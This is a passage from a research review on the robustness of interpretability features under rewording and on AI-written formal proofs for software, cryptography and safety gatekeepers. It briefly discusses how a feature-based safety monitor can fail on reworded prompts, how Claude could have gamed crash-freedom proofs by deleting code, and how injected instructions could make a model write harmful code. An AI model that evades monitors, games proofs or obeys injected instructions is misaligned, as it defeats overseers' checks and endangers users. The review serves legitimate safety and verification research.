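In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse features had in Google DeepMind's comparison. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. Comparing a finetuned model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours the test models had acquired.

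Neurons are part of the model itself, so unlike dictionary features, they don't change when somebody trains a new autoencoder, and they leave no replacement error. But a neuron's description still comes from a sample of texts. For texts outside that sample, it is as uncertain as a dictionary feature's description.

### What a synonym can do to the top features

Ideally, rewording a request should change the explanation very little. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether this holds for sparse autoencoders and transcoders in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They chose an ambiguous word in each of a set of Wikipedia sentences and compared the word's 20 strongest features before and after changing the words that preceded it. The changes ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to having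 a language model rephrase the sentence.

They measured the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of 20 share s features, the index is s/(40 − s), so sharing ten gives 0.33. Converted back into approximate numbers of shared features, the results were:

| Model and replacement | One synonym, average over layers | One synonym, worst layer | Full rephrasing, average over layers |
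|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 13 | 11 | 7 |

Most single-synonym replacements kept more than half of their top features, even in the worst layer. Under full rephrasing, only about two of the top 20 features remain in the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, and this is the case Ladner and Althoff describe when they write that almost all dominant features change.

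The numbers also come from a search over activations rather than from real reworded sentences. For each sentence and layer, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for every variant, drew a box around them and searched the box for the point that changed the features most. The box treats the activations as independent, so most of its points may correspond to no sentence, as with the embedding regions for text classifiers. Real synonyms may therefore change fewer features than the table shows. However, a better search could find a point in the box that changes even more features.

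In the main example, the original sentence is "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", and the variant replaces "someone" with "somebody". Four of the eight strongest features for "culture" in Gemma 2 2B relate to biology, and all four drop out of the top eight at the point found by the search. This shows that a safety monitor based on those features could fail somewhere in the box, but not that it would fail on the sentence with "somebody".

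### Bounds on the replacement error

Ladner and Althoff then applied formal verification to the replacement networks. For an autoencoder, their guarantee has the form

|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ δ for every x in the box and every activation i

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x. For a transcoder, the same condition applies to the difference between its output and the MLP's. In an attribution graph, the error term is a correction measured on one prompt, whereas δ limits the error throughout a set.

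The verifier, CORA, encloses the box in a zonotope and passes the zonotope through a network that computes the difference. Tracking each of the 24,576 features in GPT-2's autoencoder would take a lot of computation, but the autoencoder has only one nonlinear layer. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each feature's input over the box, and CORA uses that range to replace the feature's ReLU with a linear formula and an error interval. It can then multiply the encoder and decoder into a single 768 × 768 matrix. The median check took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

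They repeated the check with different values of δ to find the smallest one they could prove. A search for bad points gave a lower limit. For layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B's autoencoder, the median lower limit was 0.055 and the median proved bound was 0.225 with one synonym. With full rephrasings, they were 0.187 and 1.935. The error grew in later layers in all five models. In GPT-2, the lower limit rose along with the proved bound, so loose verification can't fully explain the growth.

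Retraining the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 to keep the computed bounds small reduced the median proved error by about 90%. The median was still about 50, although the boxes allowed the activations to vary by a median of only 0.69 in either direction. The proved error remained above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. The retrained autoencoder was sparser, with 14 active features on average instead of 74, but it reconstructed the original sentences slightly less well.

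The same intervals can guarantee that a feature stays among the strongest. Suppose we want the top two, and the inputs to three features have these ranges over the box:

| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 |

Only B can reach A's lowest value, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's lowest value, so the method can't guarantee that B does. The method might be too conservative, because C may never be high at a point where B is low.

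Even after retraining, this method could only guarantee that two or three of the top 20 features remain, though the true number may be higher. The retrained autoencoder has fewer than 20 active features on average, so a ranking of 20 must often include inactive ones, and some changes in the ranking may not affect the reconstruction. But the method would usually not give an auditor a guarantee that a particular warning feature stays visible.

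Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 rather than the dictionary. The model's most likely next token changed for 21% of the one-synonym variants. If the model computes something different after a harmless rewording, an accurate explanation should change too. A feature list might stay the same only because it doesn't reflect that change, and an autoencoder that always activated the same features would score perfectly on overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure the replacement error.

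These proofs treat each layer separately, using boxes drawn around recorded activations. A proof for the whole model would have to show that each layer maps every point in its box into the next layer's box. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's layer 6, and enlarging them loosens the bounds.

### Circuits with proofs

Instead of training a replacement, researchers can look for a small part of the original network that does the same job. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for image networks, with a guarantee for every image in a set of perturbation balls. If G is the full network and C is a circuit, the condition is

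‖C(x) − G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in the balls

Activations outside the circuit are held at fixed values, such as zero. α,β-CROWN checks the condition by bounding the difference between the outputs of the circuit and the full network, which are joined at a shared input. A simple algorithm starts with the full network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the condition still holds.

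They compared this with the usual approach, which checks agreement only on sample images. Each row gives averages over 100 circuits, whose parts are neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the other networks:

| Images | Parts, sampled | Parts, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the balls | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 2,971 |
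| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 612 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 180 |

All of the proved circuits hold throughout the balls by construction. For TaxiNet, they have on average one more filter than the unproved circuits, which usually fail somewhere near the samples. Computing time rises from a fraction of a second to between 3 and 50 minutes.

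A circuit may also agree with the network only because the activations outside it are fixed at zero or at their average. A second experiment tested whether circuits still agreed with the network when those activations could take any values that images in a continuous region could produce. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zeros or averages passed. The verified search again produced only circuits that passed, and they were about the same size as the others.

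Such a proof can hold for a circuit that contains unnecessary parts. Suppose three parts compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with *exclusive or*, which is true when an odd number of its inputs are true. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the first part alone gives the right answer. But removing any single part changes the output, so an algorithm that tests single removals would keep all three. The paper proves that this simple algorithm leaves no unnecessary parts if adding parts to an accurate circuit never makes it inaccurate, and gives conditions under which that is true. Even then, a different circuit might be smaller.

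These circuits can still be hard to understand, because a proof that seven filters are enough for TaxiNet doesn't explain what each filter detects. The labels on sparse features in language models are easy to read, but researchers have mostly tested them on samples instead of proving that they hold. Extending the proofs to boxes of language-model activations would bring back a form of the embedding gap, the difference between a verified region and real sentences.

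## Software proved safe for every input file

A program that unpacks compressed files has to accept any file, including one that an attacker has designed to break it, just as a chat model has to accept any prompt. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced proofs about 239 programs that test such software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each proof guarantees that the test program doesn't crash on any file smaller than 64 MB.

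A file of that size contains about half a billion bits, so the number of possible files has more than 150 million digits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible million-token prompts has only about 5 million digits. The size of the input space therefore can't be the main reason chat models are so hard to verify.

### Turning a test into a theorem

*Fuzzing* tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random or altered files and watching for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, does this continuously for open-source projects. Each project supplies a *fuzz harness*, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the Anthropic and Theorem project, OSS-Verify, turns a harness into a theorem:

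1. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, an openly documented processor design. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. A tool joins this program to a mathematical description of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically. The theorem states that the program exits normally for every file below the size limit, whatever the modelled operating system does.
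3. Claude writes a proof in the proof language Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the part that everyone has to trust, checks each step.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library, and the process starts again with the repaired program.

The claim has the form ∀x ∈ X, P(f(x)), where X is the set of files, f is the program and P means "exits normally". Stating P doesn't require explaining what the program is for, because a crash is a fault in almost any program.

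The program f is also easier to reason about than a neural network because the processor's specification defines the effect of each instruction exactly. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the rounding differences that complicate neural network verification.

A program that ignores its input and exits at once satisfies the theorem because it never crashes, so Claude could have cheated by removing library code that was hard to prove safe instead of repairing it. To discourage this, the project penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and audited all changes.

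### A bounds check and its loop invariant

Lim and colleagues give an example that is small enough to prove by hand. A library reads a block of data in pieces. The variable `cap` is the number of bytes in the block, `pos` is the number already read, and `len` is the number the caller asks for next. A correct read does the following:

```
n = min(len, cap − pos)
copy n bytes, starting at byte pos
pos = pos + n
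```

The danger is that a read might continue past the end of the block and return whatever else is in memory, such as a password. A caller can read any number of times, so we can't check every possible sequence of reads. Instead, we look for a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before a loop starts and remains true after every pass through it. Here it is

0 ≤ pos ≤ cap

The proof has two steps:

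1. When the library opens the block, `pos` is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds before a read. Since `n` is at most `cap − pos`, the last byte copied is within the block. Afterwards `pos + n` is at most `cap`, so the invariant still holds.

By induction, every read stays within the block, no matter how many there are, what lengths the caller requests or what the data contain.

The version in Lim and colleagues' example computes `n = min(len, cap)`, which is a bug because it ignores how much the caller has already read. If the block has 64 bytes and a caller reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. Step 2 cannot be proved for this version, because `pos + n` can exceed `cap`.

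The invariant also makes the subtraction in the correct version safe. These values are 64-bit numbers that can't be negative, so if `pos` ever reached 80, 64 − 80 would be 2⁶⁴ − 16, and the bounds check would allow almost any read.

The proof uses only `pos`, `cap`, `len` and `n`, not the bytes in the file. Although the inputs are arbitrary, the program's safety depends on a state space factored into a few named variables. Programmers created these variables to track what the program is doing, and each has a fixed meaning. A transformer's state is also a list of numbers, but nobody knows a short condition on those numbers that holds for every prompt and guarantees a harmless reply.

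Real libraries need much longer invariants, which describe linked structures in memory and specify which part of the program may use each buffer. Claude also had to prove them for machine code, where the variable names are gone and a value may move between the processor's registers and memory.

### Size of the proofs and bugs found

The proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Proofs in other projects are also much longer than the code. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents helped verify part of a widely used compression library, and one function of 338 lines needed 183,268 lines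 of proof script.

Proofs of this length would once have taken too much labor to be practical. Lim and colleagues recall that experts needed about twenty person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's project took a few weeks.

Nobody needs to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. People can therefore rely on Claude's proofs without trusting Claude, though they still have to trust the checker and understand the theorem.

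The attempts to prove these theorems also uncovered hundreds of bugs in libraries that fuzzing had already tested. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

For some software, Claude could prove more than the absence of crashes. Some harnesses compress a file, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original, so proving that they never fail also proves that decompression restores the original file. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its file format. That standard provided a definition of correct behaviour that people had long agreed on.

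### What the proofs assume

The theorems cover programs that run one task at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. Most phones and computers use other processors, and released software usually omits the memory checks that OSS-Fuzz adds. The proofs therefore cover real machine code, but often not the copy that people run. A guarantee for that copy requires generating and proving a new theorem, using a description of the right processor.

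A bug can also be in a trusted part. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a different verified version of zlib, written in the proof language Lean. The fuzzer found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct.

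Lim and colleagues mainly criticize the harnesses. Suppose the harness for the buggy library above opens a block, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. On the first read `pos` is 0, so the faulty bounds check gives the right answer. Claude could correctly prove that this harness never crashes, but any ordinary program that reads twice could still trigger the bug.

Fuzz harnesses often use only a small part of a library. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public and found that the harnesses called an average of 22.1% of the available functions. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, they called 6.5%.

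They propose *verification harnesses*, which interpret the input file as a list of instructions. In their example, one byte selects "open", "read" or "close", and the next gives a length. The harness skips instructions that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a block that isn't open. A theorem about all files then covers many sequences of calls as well as many different data. AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average. Ordinary fuzzing with these harnesses has already revealed new bugs, but proving the harnesses safe remains an open challenge. Such a proof requires invariants that hold between calls, like the one for `pos`.

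Even the harness in the example doesn't allow everything a legitimate program could do. It takes the size of each block from a single byte, so no block can be longer than 255 bytes, and its longest read is 63 bytes, although the rules allow 64. Both gaps are easy to close, but someone has to notice them, because a proof checker accepts a correct proof even if the theorem leaves out some cases.

### Signal's encryption

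In November 2026, Google DeepMind proved properties that go well beyond the absence of crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified parts of libsignal, the main software library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. The proofs cover the exchange of keys at the start of a conversation and the *ratchet*, which keeps replacing those keys as messages go back and forth. Among the properties are:

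- *forward secrecy*: an attacker who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages
- *post-compromise security*: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys
- *authentication*: an attacker can't pass as one of the two people.

These properties must hold against an attacker who chooses what to send, so X includes the attacker's behaviour as well as the contents of messages. Cryptographers make this precise in two standard ways. A *symbolic* proof assumes that encryption is unbreakable, so the attacker can read an encrypted message only with the right key. In a *computational* proof, the attacker can run any efficient algorithm, and the theorem bounds the attacker's chance of success, usually assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Chaudhuri and colleagues used both kinds.

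A person worked with one AI agent to write the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs without human help, producing about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, and Lean can't check whether these match what anyone intended. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but still over 500 pages at 50 lines per page.

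The agents verified unmodified machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they verified a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proofs exclude group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and *side channels*, such as the time a calculation takes. The theorems would still hold if an attacker took over the phone and read messages on the screen.

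The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal's code they covered. This is less surprising than it would be for an average library, because experts have examined Signal's code for years. The main benefit was therefore greater confidence in the code, whereas OSS-Verify led to repairs.

### Bugs without a general definition

Most software lacks the precise definitions of security that Signal's designers had to work from, and its worst faults may not cause a crash. Suppose an online shop lets a customer order −1 copies of a book and subtracts the price from the bill. Every memory access is valid, the program exits normally, and the shop loses money. To rule this out, someone has to write down that quantities must be positive.

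Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) deals with faults of this type. It defines *logic bugs* as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. But such a search can't prove that a program has none.

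A language model could also guess the implicit rules and write them down as a specification. This would make a proof possible, but the guess could be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the model of the system become the bottleneck. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) adds that no proof can establish that a specification is adequate. In that project, AI agents wrote both the specifications and the code, and nearly all the agents used the same language model. If one copy gets a rule wrong, another copy reviewing the specification may well make the same mistake.

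Examples are one way to test a specification. Someone who can't state the rule for a shop's bill in logic can still say that an order for −1 books should fail, and a tool can check whether the specification rejects that order. Examples cover only the cases someone thinks of, which is also the weakness of ordinary testing. They are still useful, because a single example may reveal a mistake that affects millions of inputs.

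### What users of a frontier model gain

These results allow someone to use code from a model they don't trust. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) treats the AI agent as an unreliable producer of code and uses separate tools to determine whether to accept its work. The strongest of these tools checks proofs that the code meets its specification for all inputs. Others run standard test cases, connect the program to independent implementations, and test whether its running time reveals secrets.

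The agent must not be able to weaken the specification. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) explains how to ensure this in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. People set the library's guarantees to its users, and the agent cannot change them. The agent may invent any intermediate statements, because Verus accepts the final guarantees only if the whole chain of proofs is valid.

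This protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves on other prompts. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model writes a decompressor that overwrites memory, the proof will fail. But a specification that covers only memory errors and correct output won't stop a correct decompressor that also sends a copy of each file to the attacker. To prevent that, the user needs to specify what else the program may do, or run it without network access.

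The guarantee covers the program, not the model that wrote it. In principle, engineers could prove that the software running a chat model never crashes, whatever the prompt, and the model could still answer any prompt with instructions for building a weapon. A guarantee about harm would cover the same input space, but "is not harmful" has no formal definition, unlike "exits normally".

In many uses, a chat model's output also can't be verified this way. A medical answer or a contract summary has no specification for a proof checker to check it against.

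### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems that act in the physical world. A verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets a safety specification, according to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier may instead prove a bound on the probability of harm.

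OSS-Verify has all three parts in an unusually favourable setting. Its world model is the description of RISC-V and Linux, its specification is "exits normally", and its verifier is Claude together with Rocq's kernel.

In this framework, an untrusted AI system can propose a plan for balancing an electricity grid, for example, together with a proof that the plan never overloads a power line. A much simpler program, the *gatekeeper*, checks the proof and rejects the plan if the proof is invalid, so nobody has to prove things about a large neural network directly. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) allocated £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed around this idea.

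Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model it relies on. Dickson considered good models unattainable for the most serious threats. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would need to model what it does inside a human body. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often unavailable. Dickson also doubted that AI would make such modelling much easier before dangerous systems arrive.

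One answer is to use a world model that includes uncertainty, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow. If a car's brakes slow it by between 4 and 8 metres per second every second, depending on the road, a proof can cover the whole range, much as abstract interpretation encloses all possible values. This works when engineers know a range that is wide enough to include every real case and narrow enough to be useful, but nobody knows such a range for the effects of an unfamiliar DNA sequence.

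Another answer is to build machines that can be formally verified. A DNA synthesiser could accept only sequences on an approved list. It would then be enough to prove that the software checks the list correctly, which is a theorem of the OSS-Verify kind. But biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and researchers who need an unlisted sequence would have to wait for approval.

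The results of 2026 show that AI can do the enormous amount of work that such proofs require, but they are weaker evidence against Dickson's main objection. Chip designers build processors to follow a written specification, so an accurate world model for software was available before the project started. No equivalent document exists for a human body or a city street. The framework therefore seems most promising for machines that people designed and least promising for biological and social harms, which include many of the dangers people fear most from advanced AI.

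### Verifying the parts around a model

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest proposal for vehicles, drones and robots. The *foundation model*, a large pretrained model such as a chat or image model, would stay outside the trusted part of the system and turn camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Ordinary software would plan the vehicle's movements from that list, and engineers would verify this software and the connections between components.

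Each component has a *contract*, which states the assumptions about its inputs and what it should deliver when they hold. A planner's contract might state that if the list contains every pedestrian within 50 metres, the vehicle keeps at least 2 metres away from all of them. The list is a factored state space, so a verifier can work with it. But if the image model misses a pedestrian, the assumption is false, and the proof no longer applies. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the image model to report its uncertainty and to return "unknown" in conditions it was not designed for.

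They also include a backup for when the vehicle is running, called the *Simplex architecture*. A capable but unverified controller normally drives, and a monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller if the vehicle is about to leave the safe region. This is similar to the shield that Corsi and colleagues tested on a robot.

The safe region plays the same role as a loop invariant. Suppose a car travels at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle d metres away, and its brakes can always slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. It can stop in time as long as

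d > v²/(2 × 5)

At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is 40 metres. If the monitor checks ten times per second, the car can travel another 2 metres at that speed before the next check, so the monitor has to start braking while the obstacle is still more than 42 metres away. While the car brakes, it always has enough distance left to stop. For example, if it starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, it has used 30 metres by the time it slows to 10 metres per second, and it needs exactly the remaining 10 to stop.

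This argument does not rely on any property of the image model, so it holds for every image the camera could produce, provided that d is correct. If d comes from the image model and the model outputs 60 metres when the obstacle is 35 metres away, the monitor starts braking too late. A separate distance sensor would help, though it also has errors. Many contracts involve facts that no simple sensor can measure, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

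Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda, not a tested system. They say its unsolved problems include how to write specifications and how to make such simplified descriptions of the world accurate.
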